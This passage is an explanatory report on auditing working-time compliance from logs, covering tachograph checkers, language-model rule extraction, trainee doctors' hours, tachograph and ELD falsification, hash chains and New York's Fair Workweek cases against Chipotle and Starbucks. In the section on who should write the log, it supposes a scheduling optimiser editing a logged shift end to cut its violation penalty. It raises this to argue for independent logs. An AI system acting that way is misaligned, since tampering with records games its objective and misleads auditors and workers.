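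Each entry then receives several labels, such as "normal day", "second driving sequence" and "first part of a split break". If a whole day does not fit, the planner still labels the parts that do. But it can't explain why the whole day doesn't fit, because it constantly tries out and withdraws labels during its search, and there is no simple way to distinguish a wrong guess from an illegal entry.

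A second program therefore runs a list of tests on the entries without a complete set of labels, such as whether the driver drove for more than four and a half hours without a proper break, or for too long in one day. In one of the paper's examples, the entries printed for a day add up to 556 minutes of driving, and the system correctly reports that the driver exceeded the nine-hour limit for a normal day. However, the planner marks the afternoon entries as illegal and the evening ones as legal. If these entries cover the whole day, the driver passed nine hours only during the last drive of the evening. The stated reason is more useful here than the marks on individual entries.

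The system also relabels the log with slightly relaxed limits. If an illegal sequence becomes legal, the driver probably missed a limit by a few minutes, and comparing the two sets of labels shows which entry was responsible. In the paper's example, a driver pauses for 16 minutes. The grammar counts pauses of at least 15 minutes as breaks, and this extra break makes the sequence illegal. With relaxed limits, the pause no longer counts as a break and the sequence is legal.

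This example is odd because Article 7 does not penalise a driver for resting a minute too long. After a 16-minute break, the driver can still take a full 45-minute break later. Unless something else was wrong with the sequence, it seems to have broken the grammar but not the law. An auditor should therefore check such near misses against the regulation's text before reporting them.

The data came from an industrial partner and covered two weeks for each of 290 drivers, mostly on deliveries within Spain. The team checked randomly selected sequences by hand and confirmed that the labels were right, but reported neither an error rate nor the number of infractions the system found. Two weeks is too short to check the compensation rule for weekly rests, which has a three-week deadline.

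The team also grouped the drivers by their habits, using only days without infractions. They left out days with infractions because a tachograph log does not show whether an infraction was deliberate or resulted from bad planning or events on the road. About 57% of the drivers were in groups that tend to split their breaks as much as possible, so a checker that handles the ambiguities of split breaks badly could misjudge a large share of logs.

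### Extracting the rules from ordinary language

All these programs need someone with expertise to write the specification, and to do so again whenever the rules change. Some researchers have tried to automate this step. Two tests from 2023 measured precision (the share of a program's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers it finds).

In *Verifying Resource Compliance Requirements From Natural Language Text Over Event Logs*, Mustroph, Barrientos and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to extract rules about who may do what from a description of a process. An ordinary program then matched the activities and people in the text with those in the log and checked the log against the rules. The team did not use GPT-4 for the check itself because of the cost and because its verdicts would have been hard to explain.

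| Process | Extracted rules: precision | Extracted rules: recall | Final check: precision | Final check: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests (the team's own example) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Bicycle manufacturing | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Declarations and permits (real log) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Most of GPT-4's mistakes were rules about activities that the text did not clearly specify. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did much worse and found only 17% of the rules in the text on meetings. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so a translator built today would probably make fewer such mistakes.

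However, a better model would not necessarily have improved the final check. Precision was lowest in the two cases where GPT-4 had extracted every rule correctly. The errors arose later, when the program compared the people in the text with those in the log. For example, the text might name a company while the log names one of its employees. A hospital would have the same problem if its rules mentioned "a nurse" and its log contained only staff numbers. The program also flagged managers who had done work they were allowed to do in place of their subordinates.

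The tool does not automatically check rules that connect several activities, such as a requirement that two different people approve a payment. Users have to check these by hand from its output.

In *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Compliance Requirements in Process Descriptions over Event Logs*, Barrientos, Winter and colleagues extracted time limits instead, mainly with hand-written language rules. The existing rules found 65% of the time expressions in 15 process descriptions, which rose to 93% after the team added new rules. They appear to have developed and tested the new rules on the same descriptions, so the figure would probably be lower for unfamiliar texts.

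The team then checked 200 synthetic cases from four processes. Precision for violations was at least 0.89 in three of the processes but only 0.10 in the fourth, a billing process, where nine out of ten reported violations were false. The program confused similar activities, such as charging a late fee and debiting an outstanding amount. It also failed to handle an unusual rule about repeating a transaction on day 10 if it had failed on day 8. An error in an early step carries over into all the later ones.

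The program also had trouble with phrases such as "not later than 30 minutes after", which combine a negation, a comparison and a reference to another event. Rest rules often have the same form, for example "not less than 11 hours after the end of the previous shift", and a program that misses the "not" reverses the rule.

Neither test had a fully independent answer key. Mustroph and colleagues compared the extracted rules with a reference list but do not say who wrote it. One author, who had not worked on the program, oversaw the planting of violations in the synthetic logs. Barrientos and colleagues generated their logs from models they had drawn from the same texts. If they misunderstood a text, the log and the answer key could contain the same error, and the test would not reveal it.

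### What an auditor learns besides yes or no

| Program | What it reports besides the verdict | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | Who broke the rule and when | Whether the formula matches the written rule |
| Alignment | Missing events, surplus events and corrected times | Whether the costs reflect likely errors |
| Granada system | Labels for the entries, the type of infraction, near misses | Whether the law, and not just the grammar, forbids the sequence |
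| Tools that extract rules from text | The extracted rules and how they were matched with the log | Whether each rule and each match is correct |

A monitor is probably the best choice for a dispute about a clear numerical limit. Its report gives a name and two times, and anyone can subtract one time from the other to check the result. Alignment is more useful for finding out why breaches keep happening, as in the Dutch municipalities. Tools that extract rules can save work on a first draft of the specification, but someone who knows the law still has to approve it.

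The tests provide less evidence about how many violations these programs miss. The Google study includes no figures on violations, Ramezani and colleagues report only false alarms, and the Granada team gives no figures. Mustroph and colleagues report recall for a real log, but the text covered only 7 of the log's 55 combinations of person and activity, and a program can't find violations of rules that its text leaves out.

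Synthetic logs partly solve this problem, because the researchers know which violations they planted. These logs can show whether a program correctly applies its specification, but not whether the specification is right or how the program handles errors that nobody thought to plant. In the Dutch permit data, 40 of the 44 alarms about the order of events were false, mostly because of poor timestamps and data entry. A synthetic log with accurate timestamps would not have produced those alarms.

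The share of violations in a synthetic log can also make a program look more precise than it would be in practice. In the test by Barrientos and colleagues, 20% of the cases contained a violation. Imagine a checker that finds 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legal cases. Here is how it would do on 10,000 cases:

| Cases with a violation | Violations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
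| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The checker is equally good in both rows, but in the second, about half of the people it accuses have done nothing wrong.

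## Whether the log matches the work that was done

A checker that applies a rule correctly still gives the wrong result if the log is false. Suppose Cleo clocks out at 20:00 on Friday, stays until 22:00 to finish her notes and starts again at 07:00 on Saturday. The log shows 11 hours of rest, the minimum allowed, but she had only 9. An auditor can discover this only from another record of the same evening, such as the times she opened patients' files.

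### Trainee doctors' hours

Several research teams have compared logged hours with hours worked for trainee doctors in American hospitals. The body that accredits their training limits them to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. It also limits the length of shifts and sets a minimum rest between them. Most programmes rely on hours that the trainees report themselves. Trainees have a reason to report too few, because their programme can lose its accreditation for violations.

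Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations compared to electronic health record*, studied a full academic year at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The hospital's electronic health record stores the time of every action a user takes. An algorithm looked for long gaps between a trainee's actions and treated the time between two long gaps as a shift. The team then counted violations of the shift and rest limits in 603 four-week blocks of work by 116 trainees:

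| Result | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More violations in the health record's log | 222 | 36.8% |
| More violations in the self-reports | 108 | 17.9% |
| The same number in both | 273 | 45.3% |

The team argues that its method may miss work trainees do without a computer but should not overstate how much they work. It could still do so, since a trainee who stayed after a shift to read files out of interest would appear to be working. Small errors matter because half of the overlong shifts exceeded the limit by about 36 minutes or less.

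Some of the gap may come from forgotten entries. The comparison included every block with at least one self-reported shift, so a trainee who reported only half of their shifts would probably show too few violations even if the hours they reported were accurate. Another 168 blocks had no self-reports, so the team had to leave them out.

Soleimani, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Measurement of Trainee Work Hours*, used a similar method for 203 trainees in internal medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. They joined computer sessions at the hospital into one working day if the gap between them was five hours or less. On days with both records, the estimate and the self-report differed by 1.38 hours on average. Such estimates can help find weeks that were too long, but they cannot distinguish a rest of 10.5 hours from one of 11. The five-hour threshold also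 hides the shortest rests, because someone who goes home for four hours appears to have worked straight through.

The trainees' reports tended to be lower than the estimates on long days and higher on short ones. They may have understated their long days, but random errors in the estimates would produce the same pattern, since the longest estimates include many that happen to be too long.

The team also calculated how often a month's average exceeded 80 hours a week, with and without work on the health record from home:

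| Year of training | Hospital work only | Including work from home |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Second | 13.0% | 21.4% |
| Third | 3.0% | 10.5% |

Work from home added only about two hours to the average week, but it more than doubled the share of first-year trainees' months that went over the limit. The paper doesn't give this share for the self-reports, so it is unclear how many of these months would have appeared to be within the limit in them.

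In *Estimation of Surgical Resident Duty Hours and Workload in Real Time*, Lin, Pierce and colleagues (2021) compared the same kind of estimate with location data from the phones of 59 surgical trainees. The location data showed eight violations of the 80-hour limit, and the health record showed six of them. Neither record is exact. The phone app counted private time in the building as work and missed work done elsewhere. Senior surgeons often saw patients before they used a computer, so the algorithm set the start to 06:00 whenever the first activity came between 06:00 and noon. This would have added four hours to the estimate for a surgeon who started at 10:00.

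Two smaller studies support the self-reports. Chadaga, Keniston and colleagues (2012), in *Correlation Between Self-Reported Resident Duty Hours and Time-Stamped Parking Data*, compared self-reported hours for 981 shifts by 60 trainees in Denver with the times the trainees entered and left the parking garage. The average difference was under five minutes, and the number of violations did not differ significantly. Todd, Fahy and colleagues (2010), in *How accurate are self-reported resident duty hours?*, found no significant difference in violations between self-reports and badge swipes for 22 surgical trainees. Swipes were missing for 18 of 450 work periods and self-reports for 44. But Buum, Duran-Nelson and Menk (2013), in *Duty-hours monitoring revisited*, found more violations in parking data than in self-reports.

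An average difference near zero can hide large errors that cancel out. Garage times also include visits to the gym or the library and the walk to and from the car, for which the Denver team allowed 30 minutes per shift. The same allowance would have removed at least a quarter of the overlong shifts in Philadelphia. When badge swipes are used instead, trainees may be able to manipulate both records, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge.

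The Denver trainees had to report their hours every day, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chadaga and colleagues cite earlier work in which monthly reports did not match daily ones. The studies give good evidence that self-reports are incomplete and miss many short overruns, but weaker evidence of deliberate understatement.

A roster would be a poor substitute for a log of the work. *Automatic Work-Hours Recorder for Medical Staff (Staff Hours)* tested a phone app on 183 people, mostly hospital staff. Trainee doctors had an average of 52.3 scheduled hours a week, but the app recorded 60.4. For nurses, the two figures were almost identical. Participants reported the scheduled hours themselves, so part of the doctors' difference could be a reporting error.

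### Falsified tachographs and driver logs

A digital tachograph keeps two records, one in a unit fixed to the vehicle and one on the driver's personal card. A driver can remove the card, keep driving and later enter the time as rest. The card then shows a legal day, but the vehicle has covered a distance that isn't recorded on any driver's card, which inspectors call missing mileage.

In Britain, traffic commissioners license haulage firms. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for CWM Transport Ltd OH2001165 and Transport Manager, Lisa Murphy* (2026) describes a case that began with number-plate cameras, which had recorded one lorry 467 times on 58 days although the firm claimed to have moved it only for its annual roadworthiness test. Inspectors later found suspected false records and extensive missing mileage across five vehicles. One driver had logged rest while driving, and another had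 used a colleague's card. The firm had never downloaded the data from its vehicle units, so it could not have noticed the missing mileage.

One of the drivers, in his first haulage job, had told the firm he could not cope with his schedules, and had driven three times without a card. An auditor who looked only at the card might have concluded that the schedules were workable, because the log omitted the driving that made them possible.

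In another case, the log included each drive but under the wrong name. *Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud* (2026) reports that a company director drove on a former employee's card, which made the log appear to show two people, each within the limits. Inspectors had received intelligence that drivers at the firm used second cards, and the vehicle unit's data confirmed the misuse.

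Drivers can also interfere with the device itself. Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* reports that police stopped a driver and found that his tachograph had been showing rest while he drove. Investigators later found that he had created 13 false records. An older Commercial Motor report, from around 2010, cites a police figure that 30% of foreign lorries were using a magnet to corrupt the recording. But that figure comes from targeted checks, so it does not apply to lorries in general.

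No official figure shows how common falsification is. *Top heavy goods vehicle (HGV) offences for prosecution* (2025) lists 53 British convictions for "tachographs and records" between April and June 2025, but this category may include other offences. Better roadside detection would not produce an unbiased estimate either. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024), inspectors can detect possible manipulation remotely and use this to choose which vehicles to stop.

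In the United States, most interstate truck drivers must use an electronic logging device. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that drivers at one 200-truck fleet allege in sworn statements that their device came with an editing service, which routinely gave them extra hours. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* counts 90 devices that the federal regulator has removed from its approved list since January 2025. The regulator did not explain what was wrong with the latest ten, so the total does not measure falsification. Concern about fake logs does extend beyond one fleet. Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* notes that federal crash investigators asked for tighter device rules in 2024 to prevent them.

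### When a clock-out is missing

Missing entries cause a simpler problem than false ones, but many checkers handle them badly. The clinic's temporal logic rule forbids a shift from starting less than 660 minutes after another ended. If Cleo forgets to clock out, the log doesn't show when her shift ended, so the checker finds no violation even if her next shift starts too soon. An employer could keep the checker from finding any violation of this rule by not recording when shifts end.

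The solution is a third verdict, "unknown", for cases in which the log does not determine whether the rule was kept. Suppose Cleo starts on Friday at 14:00, has no clock-out and starts again on Saturday at 09:00. She complied with the rule if she finished by 22:00. Other records can narrow down the time:

| Additional evidence | Possible rest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 19 h | Unknown |
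| She updated a patient's file at 21:40 | At most 11 h 20 min | Unknown |
| She also left the garage at 21:55 and did not return | 11 h 5 min to 11 h 20 min | Kept |
| Instead, she updated a file at 22:10 | At most 10 h 50 min | Broken |

In the last two rows, the auditor can reach a verdict without ever learning exactly when she finished.

For longer rules, the program needs to combine unknown parts with known ones. "Not A" is unknown if A is unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is unknown. For example, if the rule allows a short rest after a voluntary swap and the log confirms such a swap, the missing clock-out no longer matters.

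An auditor should report unknown cases separately, because counting them as legal rewards poor record-keeping and counting them as violations penalises people for faults such as a broken clock. Unknown cases can be common. In San Francisco, trainees had reported their hours on 9,761 of 14,610 working days, or 67%. Checking the rest between two days requires reports for both, so if the gaps were random, an auditor could check only about 45% of rests between consecutive working days. The actual share was probably higher, because some trainees reported far more regularly than others.

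### Returning the open questions to a person

An "unknown" result is more useful if the program also identifies what would settle the case. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a method that does this for privacy law. It takes a log and a rule, checks every condition it can against the log, and returns a new rule containing the remaining conditions.

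Some of these conditions depend on data that may arrive later, while others need human judgement. For example, the American health privacy law HIPAA allows a hospital to send a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. A program can check whether the hospital sent the information, but not what the hospital believed.

Here is how the method would work at the clinic. Imagine a rule that every rest must last at least 11 hours unless an unforeseeable surge in patients made a shorter one necessary. The log contains a 17-hour rest for Ada, a 9-hour rest for Ben and Cleo's missing clock-out:

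1. The program replaces "every rest" with the three rests in the log.
2. Ada's rest satisfies the rule, so the program removes it.
3. Ben's rest is too short, which leaves the question of whether a surge made it necessary.
4. For Cleo, the program returns two alternatives: either she finished by 22:00, or a surge made a shorter rest necessary.

If a record then arrives showing that Cleo finished at 21:50, the program runs again on the remaining conditions and removes hers. A person has to answer the question about Ben.

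Garg and colleagues prove that the process always finishes, and that any more complete version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the returned one. The returned rule therefore still covers any rest that later entries reveal.

They estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 others. The remaining 43 clauses need more human input. Working-time rules contain more numbers, so a program could probably settle a larger share of them, but someone would still have to judge exceptions such as the surge.

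### Late and conflicting records

A checker that runs while people work must also handle records that arrive late, for instance from a phone without a signal. The record of Cleo starting work on Saturday might arrive before the record of her finishing on Friday. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitor that initially treats all of time as one gap. Each message fills in one moment. If the messages carry sequence numbers, the monitor can also close the gaps between them, because nothing can have happened between message 14 and message 15.

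The monitor gives a verdict of true or false only when it has enough information, and the team proves that no late message can change that verdict. The prototype processed hundreds of events per second. This is much slower than the fastest programs for complete logs, but a hospital with 10,000 employees records a start or end only about once every seven seconds on average.

The proof covers missing values but not conflicting ones, because the team's definitions let new information fill in a missing value but not replace an existing one. An auditor whose records conflict needs another approach, such as treating the disputed time as unknown within a range. Suppose the door system has Cleo leaving at 21:50 and payroll has her finishing at 22:10. If she starts again at 09:00, her rest was between 10 hours 50 minutes and 11 hours 10 minutes, so the verdict is "unknown". If she starts at 09:30,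 she had at least 11 hours 20 minutes and the conflict doesn't affect the verdict, provided the true time lies between the two records.

### Exposing a changed line

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each line's fingerprint depends on that line and on the previous fingerprint, so changing a line also changes all the fingerprints after it.

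A toy version works as follows. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the time written as a number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1, so the first fingerprint is the remainder of 7 × 1 + 1,400 = 1,407, which is 410. Now suppose a manager changes the end of Cleo's Friday shift from 22:00 to 20:00, which turns her nine-hour rest into a legal one:

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
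|---|---|---|
| Friday, start 14:00 | 410 | 410 |
| Friday, end 22:00 (changed to 20:00) | 85 | 882 |
| Saturday, start 07:00 | 298 | 892 |
| Saturday, end 15:00 | 595 | 765 |

If the manager changes only the time, the second line no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 85. If the manager also recalculates every fingerprint, the last one changes from 595 to 765, which exposes the change only if someone else, such as the union, already has the original value. Without an outside copy of that value, anyone who controls the whole log can replace it with a consistent false one.

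The toy function is easy to defeat because it has only 997 possible results, so the manager could adjust another entry until the chain ended in 595 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match. These systems also include the name, date and author of each line.

The fingerprint protects the log only after leaving the employer's control. If the clinic sends one every night, a manager can still rewrite that day's entries before it goes out.

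A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, or that every event reached the log. If Cleo clocks out at 20:00 and keeps working, the chain will preserve the false time. If a lorry driver removes the card, it won't record any driving after that, and the chain on its record will still be intact.

### Who should write the log

The log should come from a component that neither the optimiser nor its owner can edit. Garg and colleagues assume that someone collects the logs independently, but in practice the system has to be designed that way. Suppose the clinic's optimiser could write to the log and its score included a penalty for each recorded violation. Changing the logged end of Friday's shift to 20:00 would then improve the score as much as changing the roster, and might do less harm to the rest of the score.

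An owner has a similar incentive. A haulier chooses its own logging device, so a supplier that allows secret editing could attract customers who want it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own devices. The regulator has overhauled its vetting process but, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, did not require third-party certification.

A separate component still has to allow corrections, because people do forget to clock out. It can add a new line with the corrected time, who made the correction and why, while keeping the original. An auditor can then check the log with and without the corrections. The phone app in San Francisco let trainees correct their hours before submitting them, but Lin and colleagues used the unedited times because they thought these were more likely to reveal excessive work.

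### What cross-checks add, and what they cost in privacy

Even a log that nobody can edit may be false from the start, so an auditor needs a second record with different weaknesses. The main options differ in what they can reveal about the work and about the person:

| Second record | What it can add | How it can mislead | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Swaps, cover and paid overtime | Leaves out unpaid work | Pay and sick leave |
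| Computer access | Work outside clocked hours, including at home | Leaves out work away from a computer | What the person did minute by minute |
| Phone location | Presence at the workplace | Counts private time there as work | Movements outside work |
| Doors and garages | Arrival and departure | Misses people who enter another way | Private visits to the building |
| Vehicle tracking and number-plate cameras | Driving that the tachograph missed | Does not identify the driver | Private journeys |

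Two records are more useful if different people control them. Payroll may copy the clocked times, in which case it will match the log even if the log is wrong. Vehicle tracking is more independent. Commercial Motor notes that firms often install it to get cheaper insurance, but that it can also reveal tampering with a tachograph.

There is little evidence on how much the loss of privacy matters to workers. In the study by Lin and colleagues, only 59 of 146 eligible trainees (40%) used the location app. The team attributes the low uptake partly to privacy concerns, but the app also had technical problems and worked only on iPhones, so it is unclear how much privacy concerns contributed.

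Using existing records avoids the problem of low participation because nobody has to volunteer, but it also means people may not know about the check. The Denver trainees were unaware that researchers were comparing their garage times with their reports, and the Philadelphia team had permission to use the access logs without the trainees' consent. Both teams analysed the data without identifying individuals, but an auditor investigating a particular worker's rest would have to identify that worker.

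An auditor can reduce the intrusion by requesting less data. Checking the rest rule requires only the start and end of each shift, so a location system could store only the times when someone enters and leaves the site. The auditor could also request a second record only for shifts with an unknown verdict or a rest close to the limit.

That would miss false entries that appear to be well within the rules, so the auditor should add a random sample. If 2% of shifts had false end times, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still need a second record accurate enough to show that the logged time was false.

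## What audits by authorities have found

A public authority can often demand a second record that an outside researcher could only request. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's Fair Workweek Law, which has regulated schedules at large fast-food chains since November 2017. It can subpoena an employer's files after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its two biggest cases, against Chipotle and Starbucks, each involved at least half a million alleged violations.

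### What the Fair Workweek Law requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *First Amended Fair Workweek and Paid Safe/Sick Time Petition* (2021), which it filed against Chipotle, sets out the main rules for fast-food employers:

- Workers must receive their written schedule at least 14 days before its first day.
- If the employer changes a shift by more than 15 minutes with less notice than that, it owes the worker a premium of between $10 and $75.
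- Workers may refuse added time, and the employer needs written consent for each addition.
- If a worker has less than 11 hours between a shift on one day and a shift on the next, the employer needs written consent and must pay $100. New Yorkers call this a "clopening", because the worker closes the shop at night and opens it in the morning.
- The employer must offer available shifts to current staff before hiring anyone new.

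The law originally required only a "good faith estimate" of each worker's usual hours. According to the department's *Notice of Hearing re Proposed Rules to Implement the Fair Workweek Law* (2022), amendments passed in 2021 replaced the estimate with a regular schedule and restricted cutting that schedule by more than 15%.

The rule on short nights has the same 11-hour threshold as the clinic's rest rule, but an optimiser would have to handle it differently. The $100 works like the penalty on a soft constraint, so the program could schedule a short night whenever that saves more than $100. Consent is a hard constraint, because without it the shift is illegal, whatever the saving. The program therefore needs a record of who has consented before it issues the schedule, or it has to rule out short nights.

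### Which rules a log can decide

| Rule | Records an auditor needs | What may still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days' notice | When each worker received each schedule | Very little |
| Premium for late changes | All versions of the schedule, and payroll | Who asked for the change, and why |
| Consent to added time | A dated written consent for that change | Whether the consent is genuine |
| Consent and $100 for short nights | Shift times, consent and payroll | Whether the consent is genuine |
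| No cuts above 15% | The regular schedule and every weekly one | Whether the employer had a good enough reason |
| Current staff before new hires | Shift offers, replies and hiring dates | Whether a missing offer was never made or never recorded |

*§ 7-603 Recordkeeping* of the Rules of the City of New York requires employers to keep three years of records, including every schedule with the time and method of delivery, every shift swap and every offer of a shift. Employers must be able to export electronic records in a machine-readable format. The software must not overwrite these records unless the employer keeps another copy, so an auditor should be able to compare the original schedule with later versions.

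Checking the 14-day rule takes one subtraction, but checking the premium is harder because it has exceptions. An employer owes no premium if the worker asked for the change in writing or swapped shifts with a colleague. If the manager proposed the change and the worker agreed, the premium is still due. A log entry that reads only "change agreed" could describe either case, so a checker that treated every agreement as an exception would miss violations. The department alleged that Chipotle had avoided premiums by creating false documents in which workers "waived" them.

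According to Fisher Phillips' *Top 5 Surprises for NYC Fast Food Employers* (2022), the city's draft rules added together changes to the start and end of a shift. Moving both by 10 minutes therefore counted as a 20-minute change, which exceeded the 15-minute limit for exempt changes. In the final rules, the city broadened this exemption and added an exception for some shortened shifts. A checker written from the draft could therefore flag changes as violations when the final rules allow them.

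The hiring rule needs records that no roster contains. In the notation of first-order temporal logic, it is roughly:

always (for every new employee q, current employee p and shift s: assigned(q, s) → once offered(p, s))

A full version of the formula would also need an exception for current employees who would have earned overtime on the shift. The formula reports a violation when the log has no record of a required offer, so it also reports one when the offer was made but its record was lost.

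An auditor can use the log to check whether a worker's hours were cut by more than 15%, but not whether the cut was justified. If a worker's regular schedule has 20 hours, a week with 16 is a cut of 20%. The employer can defend it by showing just cause or a genuine economic reason, and the department's *Petition DCWP v Starbucks Corporation* notes that the employer has the burden of proof. Someone has to judge the evidence of an economic reason, which might include tax returns and monthly revenue.

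### When the employer has no record

The previous section recommended a verdict of "unknown" when the log doesn't show whether an employer kept a rule. New York City law often resolves such cases against the employer. If an employer cannot produce a required record that the department has requested, a relevant fact that the department alleges is presumed true (city code, American Legal Publishing). The employer can rebut the presumption with other evidence.

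If a café adds two hours to a barista's shift and has no written consent on file, the department can allege that she never consented. The café then has to show that she did, perhaps with a text message. This presumption removes the reward for keeping poor records, but a total based on it would include some cases in which the employer followed the rule and lost the evidence.

### How the city counted violations at Chipotle

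The Chipotle petition alleges 599,693 violations between November 2017 and September 2019, affecting about 6,500 workers. The number of violations is an estimate, which the department extrapolated from evidence on a sample of Chipotle's 80 to 90 restaurants in the city. Its accuracy depends on how many restaurants the department sampled and how it chose them.

The law sets relief and penalties per employee and per instance, so one event can count several times. Here is an invented week for one worker:

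| What happens | Rule broken | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule arrives 10 days ahead | Notice | 1 |
| On Monday, the manager adds two hours to Wednesday's shift, and the worker agrees only orally | Consent to added time | 1 |
| Payroll shows no premium for the change | Premium | 1 |
| The worker finishes on Friday at 22:00 and starts on Saturday at 06:00, without consent or the $100 | Short nights | 1 |

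That makes four violations, or five if the missing consent and the missing $100 count separately. The department estimated 3.4 violations per worker per week at Chipotle.

A single bad decision can also cause many violations. If the manager sends the late schedule to 20 workers, the result is 20 violations of the notice rule alone. The totals in these cases therefore show how often workers' rights were allegedly violated, but not how many bad decisions managers or programs made.

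The petition put the relief owed to workers at about $151 million, or $252 per violation. Restaurant Business calculated that civil penalties of $500 per violation could have added nearly $300 million. Chipotle called the case "a dramatic overreach" in a statement to FastCasual. It settled in 2022 for $20 million, or $33 per alleged violation, in an agreement that also covered sick leave.

### The Starbucks settlement

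On 1 December 2025, New York City announced that Starbucks would pay $38.9 million. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began investigating in 2022, after dozens of complaints about several shops. It found signs of a wider pattern in reports from hundreds of employees and data from Starbucks, and extended the investigation to all of the company's more than 300 shops in the city.

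It concluded that Starbucks had committed more than half a million violations since 2021. Most employees had never received a regular schedule, the company had routinely cut hours by more than 15%, and it had hired new workers while denying existing ones the chance to take more shifts.

Over 15,000 workers share more than $35.5 million, and the other $3.4 million covers penalties and costs. Most hourly employees receive $50 for each week they worked between 4 July 2021 and 7 July 2024, so someone who worked for 78 weeks gets $3,900. The amount doesn't depend on what happened to that person in a given week, so the city doesn't have to judge each week for each worker. For the same reason, the payments don't show who was affected most.

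The announcement does not break down the half million by rule or explain how the department calculated it. At $50 per week worked, the $35.5 million in payments covers about 710,000 weeks, which implies roughly 0.7 violations per worker per week. This is about a fifth of the rate alleged at Chipotle, but the two totals may not count the same things, so the difference is not reliable evidence that Starbucks complied better.

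The total number of violations depends heavily on how missing regular schedules are counted. If each worker without one counts as a single violation, missing schedules contribute about 15,000 at most. If each week without one counts, and most employees never had one, missing schedules could contribute more than 355,000, over half of the total.

An auditor repeating the count would also need two versions of the rules, because the amended regulations took effect in June 2022, almost a year into the period the settlement covers.

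No court has confirmed the figure. The city writes that its investigation "found" the violations, while Restaurant Dive (2025) describes them as allegations that Starbucks resolved through a consent order. WABC's *Starbucks settlement with New York City will give backpay* (2025) refers to a lawsuit that found repeated violations, but this was an administrative case, according to the law-firm page *Did Starbucks Break New York City's Fair Workweek Scheduling Law?* Companies sometimes settle because they expect to lose, or because fighting on would cost more. The settlement is therefore reasonable evidence that Starbucks had a widespread problem, but much weaker evidence that there were more than 500,000 violations.

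The number of violations also can't be worked out from the size of the payment. At $200 per violation, the lowest rate of relief in the Chipotle petition, half a million violations would have cost Starbucks $100 million in relief alone, almost three times what it agreed to pay workers.

### Starbucks's reply

In *Navigating NYC's Fair Workweek Law* (2025), Starbucks supports the law's aim but calls its rules complex. It says the violations concerned compliance and "are not about withholding wages or failing to pay partners" (employees). It told WABC that the law is "notoriously challenging to manage" and that nearly every retailer in the city has the same difficulties.

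Starbucks gives two examples of small changes that can cause trouble. In the first, someone who normally works 20 hours calls out for three of them, and the shop asks a colleague to cover. The risk is in the colleague's extra hours, because the shop needs the colleague's written consent and may owe them a premium. The absence itself is unlikely to be the violation, since the law restricts cuts above 15% and three hours is exactly 15% of 20. The city's recordkeeping rule also recognises that an employer may owe no premium when a worker is late or absent.

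In the second example, a shift starts two hours later than planned, with the same total hours and pay. This can still trigger a premium, because the rule is meant to protect people who have arranged childcare or a second job around their shifts. A later finish can matter to them even if their pay doesn't change.

The company is right that the law creates a lot of paperwork. Even when two baristas swap shifts for a doctor's appointment, the employer has to record the shifts and both names.

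The claim about pay is harder to accept in full, because unpaid premiums aren't among the three main findings in the city's announcement. They were part of an earlier case about a single Starbucks in Brooklyn, in which the company agreed to pay more than $112,000 to 48 workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Commissioner Mayuga Announce More Than $2.6 Million* (2025). Workers whose hours Starbucks cut also earned less, even if it paid them for every hour they worked.

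### Did the scheduling software cause the violations?

The city attributes the violations to Starbucks and does not mention a program. According to HR Brew's *Legislative lowdown* (2025), a barista told the news site Gothamist that the company's scheduling system made it hard for her colleagues to cover everyday expenses, but she could have meant the software, managers' decisions or both. The case is therefore evidence about Starbucks's schedules, not about any optimiser.

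Starbucks lists "Automated Regular Scheduling" among the upgrades it has made since the claims. This suggests that its earlier tools did not produce regular schedules automatically, which would be an easy mistake to make. An optimiser that plans each week from scratch to match expected sales has no reason to keep anyone's hours stable. To respect the 15% limit, it needs last year's or last month's regular schedule as an input and a constraint such as:

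hours this week ≥ 0.85 × hours in the regular schedule

For a worker with 20 regular hours, the minimum is 17. To allow larger cuts for just cause, a programmer would have to let a manager switch the constraint off, and the log should then record who did so and why.

### What happens after a settlement

The consent order requires Starbucks to keep and produce detailed, machine-readable records of its schedules and compliance (Rodriguez, 2026, *Brewed for Trouble*). The recordkeeping rule already requires most of this of every fast-food chain. The order also sets up a reserve fund for workers with claims from 8 July 2024 until the order was signed. Workers have to file those claims themselves, so the fund will probably miss people who don't know their schedule broke a rule.

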